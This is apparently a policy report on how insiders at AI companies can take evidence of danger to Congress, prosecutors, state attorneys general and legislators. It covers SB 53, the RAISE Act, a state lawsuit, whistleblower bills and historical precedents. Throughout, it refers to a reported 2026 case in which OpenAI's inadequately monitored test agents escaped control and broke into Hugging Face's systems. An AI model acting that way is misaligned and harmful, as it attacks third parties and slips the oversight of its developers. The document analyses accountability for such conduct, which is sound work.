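The tobacco referral followed a hearing in April 1994 at which the chief executives of seven companies said they did not believe their products were addictive. Two weeks later, former Philip Morris scientists testified that their animal experiments at the company had shown that nicotine was addictive. Members of both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate, and seven months later sent a 107-page memorandum laying out the evidence. The department used five grand juries but never charged the executives with perjury, which is hard to prove when the statement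 is about what someone believes.

In 1999, the Justice Department sued the tobacco companies under civil racketeering law, which required less proof than a criminal case. A federal judge ruled against them in 2006 and ordered them to better disclose the risks of smoking. An AI company accused of hiding a danger might face a civil case after prosecutors decide against a criminal one.

A company is easier to prosecute when it has broken a specific safety rule. In 2008 Representative George Miller, who chaired the House Education and Labor Committee, referred a manager of the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah to prosecutors. Nine people had died at the mine the previous August. Miller alleged that the manager had made false statements and had failed to report an earlier accident, as the law required. In 2012 the mine's operator, Genwal Resources, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors, one of them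 for failing to promptly report a collapse that had happened months before the deaths. It agreed to pay $500,000, but prosecutors charged no individual.

A referral can also fail to lead to charges after a thorough investigation. After their joint inquiry into the financial crisis, PSI's leaders referred evidence about Goldman Sachs, including testimony by its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein. The Justice Department announced in August 2012 that it would not bring charges.

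### The Clemens trial

Henry Waxman and Tom Davis, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the House Oversight Committee, referred the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens to prosecutors two weeks after he testified in February 2008. A grand jury indicted him in August 2010. The judge declared a mistrial in July 2011 because prosecutors had shown the jury evidence that he had excluded. A second jury acquitted Clemens in June 2012, more than four years after the referral.

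The prosecution depended heavily on Brian McNamee, Clemens's former trainer, who said he had injected him with steroids and human growth hormone. The defense attacked McNamee's honesty. Andy Pettitte, a former teammate who had recalled Clemens admitting to using the hormone, conceded at trial that there was a 50 percent chance he had misunderstood. An AI insider who was the main witness against an executive would face similar questions, so emails and logs from the time would be valuable even if the insider was truthful.

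The committee's investigation of steroids in baseball also led to a conviction. In a 2005 interview, another player, Miguel Tejada, misled committee staff about a teammate's drug use. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2009 and received a year of probation.

### Danger that breaks no federal law

Prosecutors cannot charge a company merely for creating a danger. No general federal law requires an AI developer to monitor its agents during internal tests, so an insider's proof that OpenAI had tested dangerous models carelessly would not necessarily prove a federal crime.

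The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it a crime to break into other people's computers. But its main hacking offenses apply only to someone who acted intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI's employees are not known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Evidence that managers knew agents were entering other companies' systems and let the tests continue would make a prosecution more plausible, although ignoring a risk is different from intending a break-in.

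An insider might do better to look for a broken promise. If the company told consumers it closely monitored its tests, but internal records showed otherwise, the FTC could accuse it of deception. The agency would still have to show that the promise was likely to matter to consumers, which is harder for a claim about internal testing than for one about the product they use.

State attorneys general may have more legal grounds to act. They enforce state consumer protection and nuisance laws, and a few can now enforce laws written for frontier AI developers. Most are elected, so they do not depend on the president for their jobs. A member of Congress can send evidence to them as well as to federal officials. In 1951, Estes Kefauver's Senate committee on organized crime referred possible perjury to both the Justice Department and a New York district attorney.

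### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, on the condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes RAISE as harmonizing directly with SB 53, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists several differences.

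| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None in the act itself |
| Other provisions | Limits on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Developers must register with the state |

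In California, the deadline for reporting an incident shortens to 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties. In New York, companies report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

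California's SB 53 might not protect an insider. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed the same danger might not qualify. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general or a "federal authority," but whether a member of Congress counts as one is untested.

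Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives examples of what these laws cover, such as theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the definition. Under SB 53, deceptive behavior must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

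Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it. In November, Singer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California needed to ensure that companies reported enough information about serious incidents to the government, so the law may still have a gap there.

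### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI. His office opened an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He filed suit in state court in San Francisco on November 16, less than seven weeks after the subpoena (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In its Backpage investigation, PSI took almost nine months to get from its first subpoena to a request for a court order.

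The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, general laws in its caption. The state's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state's nuisance law lets a court order someone to stop endangering the public.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it was testing them under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

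The state still has to prove these allegations, and the nuisance claim may be difficult. A public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and had one main victim. California could answer that careless testing puts many other networks at risk. The warnings the two OpenAI employees reportedly gave would help the state show that the company could have foreseen the attack, so an insider with copies of those warnings has good reason to consider giving them to Bonta's office as well as to Congress.

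Other states have taken a gentler approach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding transparency and accountability from the company. Like an oversight letter, such a demand is not legally binding, but an attorney general who is unhappy with the answer can follow it with a subpoena.

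### Could federal law override the states?

As of late November 2026, no federal statute had broadly overridden state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the Trump administration's attempts to override them without a statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it.

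None of this cancels SB 53 or RAISE. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel them. Its argument about the president is strong, because an executive order is not a federal law that overrides state law. A court could still strike down a state law if the task force sues.

Congress could override the states by statute. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are central to SB 53 and RAISE. It would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's lawsuit might survive it. One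 of the bill's sponsors, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stronger rules.

### Pressing an agency for a result

A member who has sent a referral may ask what happened to it and criticize the agency for doing nothing. Pressing an official who is deciding a case in a judge-like role is riskier.

In the 1950s, the FTC was considering whether the flour company Pillsbury had broken antitrust law by buying two competitors. Before the commissioners reached a final decision, a Senate subcommittee summoned the FTC's chair and some of his colleagues. The senators wanted tougher enforcement and criticized the legal reasoning in the commissioners' preliminary opinion. In 1960, the FTC ordered Pillsbury to sell the businesses. In *Pillsbury Co. v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court set that order aside because the senators had intruded on the commissioners' decision-making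 and deprived Pillsbury of the appearance of a fair hearing. The FTC then dropped the case.

The *Pillsbury* rule does not stop a member from asking the FTC to investigate an AI company. Courts are much less strict about political pressure when an agency is deciding whether to investigate. Senator Lowell Weicker had urged the SEC to investigate the steelmaker Wheeling-Pittsburgh, which resisted the agency's subpoena. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that a senator's complaint could prompt an investigation as long as the SEC decided for itself that one was justified. A committee chair with an insider's evidence should therefore send it early and keep the agency's reply as proof that it made its own decision.

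Members should be especially careful with prosecutors. In October 2006, Senator Pete Domenici called David Iglesias, the US attorney in New Mexico, to ask about the timing of charges in a corruption case that might have affected that year's elections. The Senate Ethics Committee later admonished Domenici for creating an appearance of impropriety. Members can more safely ask about a decision after prosecutors have made it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025) notes that some members did so after the Justice Department moved to drop its case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams.

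### How Congress can damage a prosecution

Publicity from congressional hearings can delay a trial or undo a conviction. In 1952, a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of Denis Delaney, a former federal tax collector in Boston. A House subcommittee had held widely reported hearings about him after his indictment, and the trial judge had refused to wait for the publicity to fade. The court held that the government must accept a later trial if it chose to hold such hearings, but it did not say that Congress had to cancel them.

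Immunity can do more lasting harm to a prosecution, as it did to the case against Oliver North. Committee interviews can complicate a case even without immunity. In June 2022 the Justice Department complained that the House's January 6 committee had not shared its interview transcripts, which prosecutors needed to assess witnesses and prepare for trials. If an insider tells a committee one version of events and a grand jury a slightly different one, defense lawyers will use the difference to attack the insider's credibility.

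Staff can reduce these risks by talking to prosecutors before scheduling a hearing or seeking immunity, but the committee may still decide that the public should not have to wait. In June 1973, the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, asked Senator Sam Ervin's committee to postpone its televised hearings because he feared they would damage his cases. The committee refused, and a jury still convicted three of President Nixon's closest former aides a year and a half later.

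## Turning a disclosure into law

When an insider reveals a danger that no existing law covers, Congress can pass a law requiring every AI developer to act differently in future. But most bills fail, and several people can block a bill without a vote.

### From draft to signature

Suppose copies of the two OpenAI employees' reported warnings persuade a senator that developers should have to monitor AI agents during internal tests. The senator's bill would have to pass through these stages:

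| Stage | Who can stop or weaken the bill | How the disclosure can help |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The sponsor, by settling for a weaker text | Shows which practices the law has to cover |
| Committee | The chair, by never scheduling a markup, or a majority of the members | Gives members evidence for a hearing and for amendments |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, who controls the schedule, or any 41 senators | Gives undecided senators a reason to vote yes |
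| House | The committee chair, the Speaker or a majority | Does the same for representatives |
| Agreement between the chambers | Negotiators for either side | Helps staff notice a change that would exempt the dangerous practice |
| Signature | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | Makes a veto harder to defend in public |

An insider can probably help most with the drafting. Each chamber employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn a member's idea into legal text, but they need someone to tell them how AI companies work. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a law that covered only released models would not have applied to them. A law that required "monitoring" might let a company record everything and read none of it. Someone who had worked on a company's monitoring alerts could suggest requiring a person to review certain kinds of alerts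 within a fixed time.

Companies also offer lawmakers their own bill text. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) described one such effort in October. A developer knows the technology better than most congressional staff, but it also knows which rules would burden it least. An insider can tell staff what a company's draft leaves out.

Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, sends it to a committee based on its subject. The bill's wording therefore affects which committee chair controls it.

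House members can get around an unwilling committee chair with a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 members sign it. The Senate has no practical equivalent. In November 2025 the House minority used a petition with only four Republican signers to force a vote on a bill to release the Epstein files, and the bill passed 427–1.

Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

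Most bills, like a resolution to enforce a subpoena, need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so any AI safety law will need some Republican support next year. The Senate can pass certain budget bills without 60 votes, but its rules would almost certainly keep a testing requirement out of those bills.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning it. In that case the bill dies, so a bill passed in the last days of a Congress is at particular risk.

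President Trump's response to an AI safety bill is hard to predict. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, told Axios later that month that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune knows Trump's thinking better than most people, but he wanted a bill, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful.

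### How long it can take

Congress can act quickly when insider evidence coincides with a crisis. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an executive at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman that the company's accounting might ruin it. Enron went bankrupt that December. House investigators released her letter in January 2002, and she testified in February. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on corporate accounting. Her evidence helped explain what had gone wrong at Enron, but the bill moved quickly in large part because the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud.

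Tobacco legislation took much longer. Henry Waxman chaired the House hearings on nicotine addiction in 1994, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009, in a law that Waxman sponsored. The evidence was strong throughout those 15 years, but the industry strongly opposed regulation.

### Attaching a bill to one that must pass

Sponsors often try to get around a stalled committee by adding their bill to one that Congress can hardly avoid passing. The usual choices are spending bills, which keep the government open, and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961. Unrelated measures are easier to attach in the Senate, because House rules generally require an amendment to be on the same subject as the bill.

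Aviation safety reform became law after an insider's disclosure. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee investigated, and a former Boeing manager, Ed Pierson, testified that he had warned the company about conditions at its factory. In December 2020, Congress passed a law tightening aircraft certification as part of a spending package of several thousand pages.

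A must-pass bill can become law even after a veto. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. That bill also created a national program for AI research and new protections for people who report money laundering.

Attaching a measure to the defense bill does not always get it past a committee chair who opposes it, however. The leaders who negotiate the final bill usually consult the committee responsible for each provision unrelated to defense, and a chair who objects can often keep one out. Senator Grassley got several measures into the 2026 defense bill, which passed the Senate 77–20, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Secures Judiciary Committee Priorities in FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. They included bills on local law enforcement and protection for retired Supreme Court justices, both subjects for the Judiciary Committee,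 which he chaired.

### Why Congress cannot punish one company

An insider's evidence may make members of Congress want to punish the company responsible. The Constitution bars them from doing so through a bill of attainder, which punishes someone without a trial, or an ex post facto law, which makes past conduct criminal or increases the punishment for it.

*United States v. Lovett* (1946) involved a clear example of a bill of attainder. Representative Martin Dies had accused dozens of federal employees of subversion in a speech to the House. Congress then used a 1943 spending bill to stop the government from paying three of them. The Supreme Court struck down the pay ban because Congress had in effect found the three men guilty and barred them from government jobs without a trial.

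A law can single someone out without being a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that took custody of one former president's papers. It asked three questions:

1. Does the burden resemble a traditional punishment, such as prison, confiscation or a ban from an occupation?
2. Does the law reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment?
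3. Does the legislative record show that Congress meant to punish?

Members' motives can therefore matter more here than in a dispute over a subpoena. If a senator says on the floor that a bill will punish OpenAI for what it did, the company's lawyers can quote that against the law, but a few angry speeches would rarely be enough to defeat a law with a convincing safety purpose.

Three possible responses to the Hugging Face break-in show where the limit lies.

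A law fining OpenAI $1 billion for the break-in would be unconstitutional because it would name the company, declare it responsible and punish it, all without a trial.

**A law requiring every developer above a certain size to monitor its internal tests** would be valid, even if only one company was large enough at first. The aviation law of 2020 set a deadline after which regulators could not certify new airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. In practice, the deadline threatened only two versions of Boeing's 737 MAX, but it was still a general rule about future aircraft. Boeing fought it in Congress, which lifted the deadline in a December 2022 spending bill and required other safety improvements instead.

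**A law banning agent tests for five years by any developer whose agents had already broken into another company** would be harder to judge. It names nobody, but everybody would know which companies it meant. Two appeals court decisions from 2002 point in different directions:

- After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress banned from Prince William Sound in Alaska any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989, two days before the accident. The court upheld the ban because Congress could reasonably want to protect the sound from another spill.
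- New York had forbidden the utility Consolidated Edison to charge its customers for the cost of an outage at a nuclear plant. The court struck down that law as a punishment for the company's alleged carelessness.

The five-year ban would be easier to defend if a developer could end it early by showing that it could now contain its agents, because the law would then look more like a safety measure than a punishment.

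Congress may also name a company in a law when it has a convincing reason. In a 2017 defense bill, it banned federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban as a way of protecting government computers. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the attainder clause protects corporations, though lower courts have applied it to them or assumed that it covers them.

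The ban on ex post facto laws is narrower, because the Supreme Court has limited it to criminal punishment since *Calder v. Bull* (1798). If Congress made unmonitored agent tests a crime in 2027, prosecutors could charge a manager who ran such a test after the law took effect, but they could not charge anyone under it for a test run in July 2026.

Congress has more freedom to impose civil duties based on past events. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress require coal companies to compensate miners with black lung disease who had left their jobs before the law existed. Congress could probably require AI developers to report earlier break-ins by their agents, or to keep the logs they still have. An insider's evidence about 2026 could lead Congress to require developers to reveal what happened that year, even though the new law could not retroactively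 make that conduct a crime.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act grew out of insiders' 2024 disclosures about OpenAI's exit agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

 The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar companies from firing, demoting, blacklisting or otherwise retaliating against current and former employees and contractors for lawfully reporting any of the following:

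- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Insiders could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a supervisor, or any member or committee of Congress. They would have to prove only that they reasonably believed what they reported, not that it was correct.

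Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the person could sue and ask for a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The protection for reports of danger matters most, because careless AI testing often breaks no law. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring would have had a good claim if the company had punished them for it. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired would have had a weaker claim, because their reported contacts were with outside safety researchers, who are not on the bill's list of protected recipients. The three would have had to show that OpenAI fired them for raising the danger with managers or the government.

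In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the bill the strongest proposal so far but identify three gaps. It would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not penalize the company for writing one. It does not cover unpaid outside testers. It does not say whether taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation. The last gap looks the easiest to close, since that would take only one added sentence. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, adds that the bill does not protect reports about violations of state AI laws.

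The bill has made little progress:

- **May 15, 2025:** Grassley introduced it, and the Senate sent it to the HELP Committee. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee the same day and has had no vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.
- **June 2025:** Twenty-two groups wrote to HELP's Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, to support it.
- **June 2026:** The tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792* page still listed no action since the referral. Only one of HELP's 23 members had cosponsored the bill.
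- **June 2026:** Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included whistleblower protections.
- **October 2026:** The full House had passed its defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

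In early December, Congress had not finished the defense bill, and it was not publicly clear whether the amendment would make it into the final version. Senators propose hundreds of amendments to the defense bill each year, and most never get a vote. If this one fails, the whistleblower bill will expire on January 3.

Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, questioned OpenAI himself and wrote the bill, but he could not schedule a markup for it because, as his office acknowledged, the HELP Committee had jurisdiction. An insider who took him evidence of retaliation would have reached perhaps the most interested senator in Congress but would still have needed Senator Bill Cassidy, HELP's chair, to act. It would make sense for the insider to ask Grassley's staff which committee controlled the remedy and to offer the evidence to that committee too.

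Controlling the right committee would not have been enough by itself. Grassley also cowrote a bill to protect people who report criminal price-fixing, and that bill went to Judiciary. The Senate first passed it in 2013, but it did not become law until December 2020 because the House repeatedly failed to act on it.

Bernie Sanders, HELP's likely next chair, had not cosponsored the whistleblower bill by June 2026, though that does not mean he opposes it.

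### Three proposals for AI safety

The whistleblower bill would help Congress learn about dangers, but it would not set safety rules for AI. Three proposals from 2026 would set such rules, in very different ways.

| Proposal | What it would require | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Reasonable steps to prevent harm, with power for the government to block unsafe models | Not known to have been introduced |
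| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents | Introduced in July; no known floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September; no known vote |

#### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

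The talks seemed close to success in early September, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

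A duty of care would make an insider's evidence especially valuable. Whether a company took reasonable steps depends partly on what it knew, so a written warning that managers ignored could decide a case. But "reasonable" is vague, so companies might not know what the law required until a regulator or judge told them.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with five cosponsors. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are its best-known supporters. Its duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

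Independent auditors might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its tests, if the audits covered internal testing and the company gave the auditors enough access. An insider could tell Congress or the regulator about anything the company kept from them. Audits and reports mainly reveal a danger, so someone also needs the authority to stop it.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill in October. Many Democrats consider it unacceptable because it would override state laws (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It is unclear whether the bill was among the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer.

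#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Representative Casar would go furthest. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator writes safety rules, ABC News reported.

A pause would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if it had covered the models OpenAI was testing. Supporters can argue that a developer should not continue when its own staff say they cannot control what they are building. Opponents can answer that a pause would also stop useful work and let foreign developers catch up. Lawmakers would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know when it was about to break the law. The bill has the least Republican support of the three, so it seems the least likely to get 60 votes in the Senate.

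#### What could pass next year

Hashim and Irwin expected none of these proposals to pass in 2026. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair Senate Commerce in January, has published her own framework calling for "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by the government and independent experts. The framework does not mention overriding state laws.

Disagreement over state AI laws may decide whether Congress passes anything. Many Republicans want to replace those laws with one national standard, many Democrats refuse to give them up, and a bill needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. An insider's evidence can convince both parties that the danger is real without bringing them any closer to agreeing on who should regulate it.

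### How many AI bills become law

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that one recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and enacted none. It doesn't name the Congress or cite a source, though the description roughly fits the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024. Any such count depends on what qualifies as an AI bill, and a count of standalone bills misses any that Congress attached to larger bills.

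Congress passed at least six AI laws between 2020 and 2025:

| Law | Year | How it passed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOGAN Act | 2020 | Separate bill | Supported research on detecting AI-generated media |
| AI in Government Act | 2020 | Spending bill | Guided agencies' use of AI |
| National AI Initiative Act | 2021 | Defense bill | Coordinated federal AI research |
| AI Training Act | 2022 | Separate bill | Trained federal purchasing staff |
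| Advancing American AI Act | 2022 | Defense bill | Set further rules for agencies' use of AI |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 2025 | Separate bill | Made platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones |

Half of these laws passed as part of a larger bill. Five dealt with research or the government's own use of AI, and none set safety rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

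The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only one of the six that put significant new duties on private companies. It dealt with a narrow problem, President Trump supported it, and teenage victims had spoken publicly about the harm. The House passed it 409–2. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate but could not agree on a broader AI safety bill a year later.

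## Setting the agenda without enforcing the law

Even without a new law, a disclosure can change a company's behavior if it makes people with other kinds of power deal with a problem they had ignored.

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which problems officials, companies and the public must attend to. A Senate committee uses it when it holds a hearing on unmonitored tests. Enforcement power is the authority to order someone to comply with existing law, or to fine, sue or prosecute them for breaking it. California's attorney general used this power when he sued OpenAI.

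Publicity alone doesn't oblige anyone to act on a warning about AI, even if millions of people read it. The warning reaches the agenda when someone with authority has to respond to it, for example because a committee chair has asked the head of the FTC why the agency hasn't opened a case.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings as examples. This is expensive, and much of it finds nothing wrong. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress makes it easy for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies, and responds when they complain. The paper argued that Congress had good reason to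 prefer fire alarm oversight, so a lack of police patrol oversight did not prove that Congress was neglecting its supervision of agencies.

An insider's disclosure can prompt "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress responds to complaints. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists whistleblowers among the people who make such complaints.

The theory was about agencies and fits AI companies imperfectly. An agency must publish its proposed rules and answer requests for records, so many outsiders can notice a problem, but they have no comparable view of an AI company's internal tests. GAO's covert test of four chatbots was a kind of patrol, but it could cover only publicly available products. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, hardly anyone except OpenAI's staff could have raised an alarm about how it monitored its agents.

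Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that individual legislators still have to decide whether to intervene after an alarm. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), committees often respond to alarms because oversight makes them look good to voters and interest groups. A disclosure about how long a company keeps its logs may therefore attract less interest than a scandal, even if the logs matter more.

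Legislators must also work out whether the alarm is false. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) examines this kind of problem in agencies, where officials usually know more than the legislators supervising them. The gap in knowledge is at least as wide with an AI company. A senator who cannot check a technical claim can still ask what the person gave up to make it. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is more believable than someone who profits from it, but a sincere person can still be wrong.

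### The skeptic's argument

A skeptic might doubt that telling Congress is worth the risk:

1. Congress cannot order an AI company to stop doing something dangerous.
2. It seldom passes laws about AI.
3. Telling Congress about the danger therefore achieves little.

The first premise is true unless Congress passes a law, and the second has been true so far. But the conclusion follows only if companies never change their conduct for any other reason, and they sometimes do.

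An industry may reform itself to avoid a law it would like even less. In March 2005 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on steroids in baseball, and members then introduced bills that would have suspended a player for two years after a first positive test. That November the team owners and the players' union agreed to raise the suspension for a first positive test from 10 days to 50 games. Fisher Phillips' *A Closer Look at Congressional Investigations* treats the agreement as a practical effect of the inquiry, although the law firm is critical of such hearings. Congress could also have ended baseball's exemption from antitrust law, so the sport had a lot to lose. An AI company that expects a filibuster to kill any safety bill has less reason to reform voluntarily.

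Congress can press an agency that has power over the company. After the public learned in 2000 that faulty Firestone tires had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting reports of defects, but the agency was slow to do it. House members sharply criticized the delay at a hearing in February 2002, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later. Members also complained at that hearing about an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings. But the agency then issued a rule so weak that a court struck it down, and the agency still had no valid replacement in September 2004.

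**Lawsuits.** Evidence that reaches Congress can help people who can sue. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents. In 1994 copies reached Representative Henry Waxman's subcommittee. The company subpoenaed Waxman and a colleague to recover them, but a federal appeals court sided with the congressmen in 1995 under the Speech or Debate Clause. Meanwhile, states were suing the industry, and internal documents strengthened their cases. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, more than a decade before Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Congress deserves only part of the credit, because reporters and the states' lawyers also had copies of the documents.

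**Investors and customers.** A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might avoid one whose agents had broken into another company. Investors may react too, but their interests can conflict with safety. If a hearing makes a long delay to a new model more likely, shareholders may push the company to release it sooner.

State legislators can use the record of a congressional hearing to draft their own bills. But California and New York passed their AI safety laws without waiting for Congress, so an insider who wants a new law could go directly to a state legislator.

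Conduct can therefore change without an order or a new law. But in most of these cases, someone else had the power to impose consequences, and Congress made them more likely to use it.

### Studies of congressional hearings

The best statistical evidence on the effects of hearings is about federal agencies. Feinstein (2017, *Congress in the Administrative State*) collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies, published from 1991 to 2012, from inspectors general, GAO, and editorials in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

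Feinstein recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within 12 months, and whether a similar criticism appeared in the following year. He matched each of the 5,202 criticisms that were followed by a hearing with one that was not, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. He also made the pairs as similar as possible in nine other ways, including press attention and the political differences between the agency, the committee and the full chamber.

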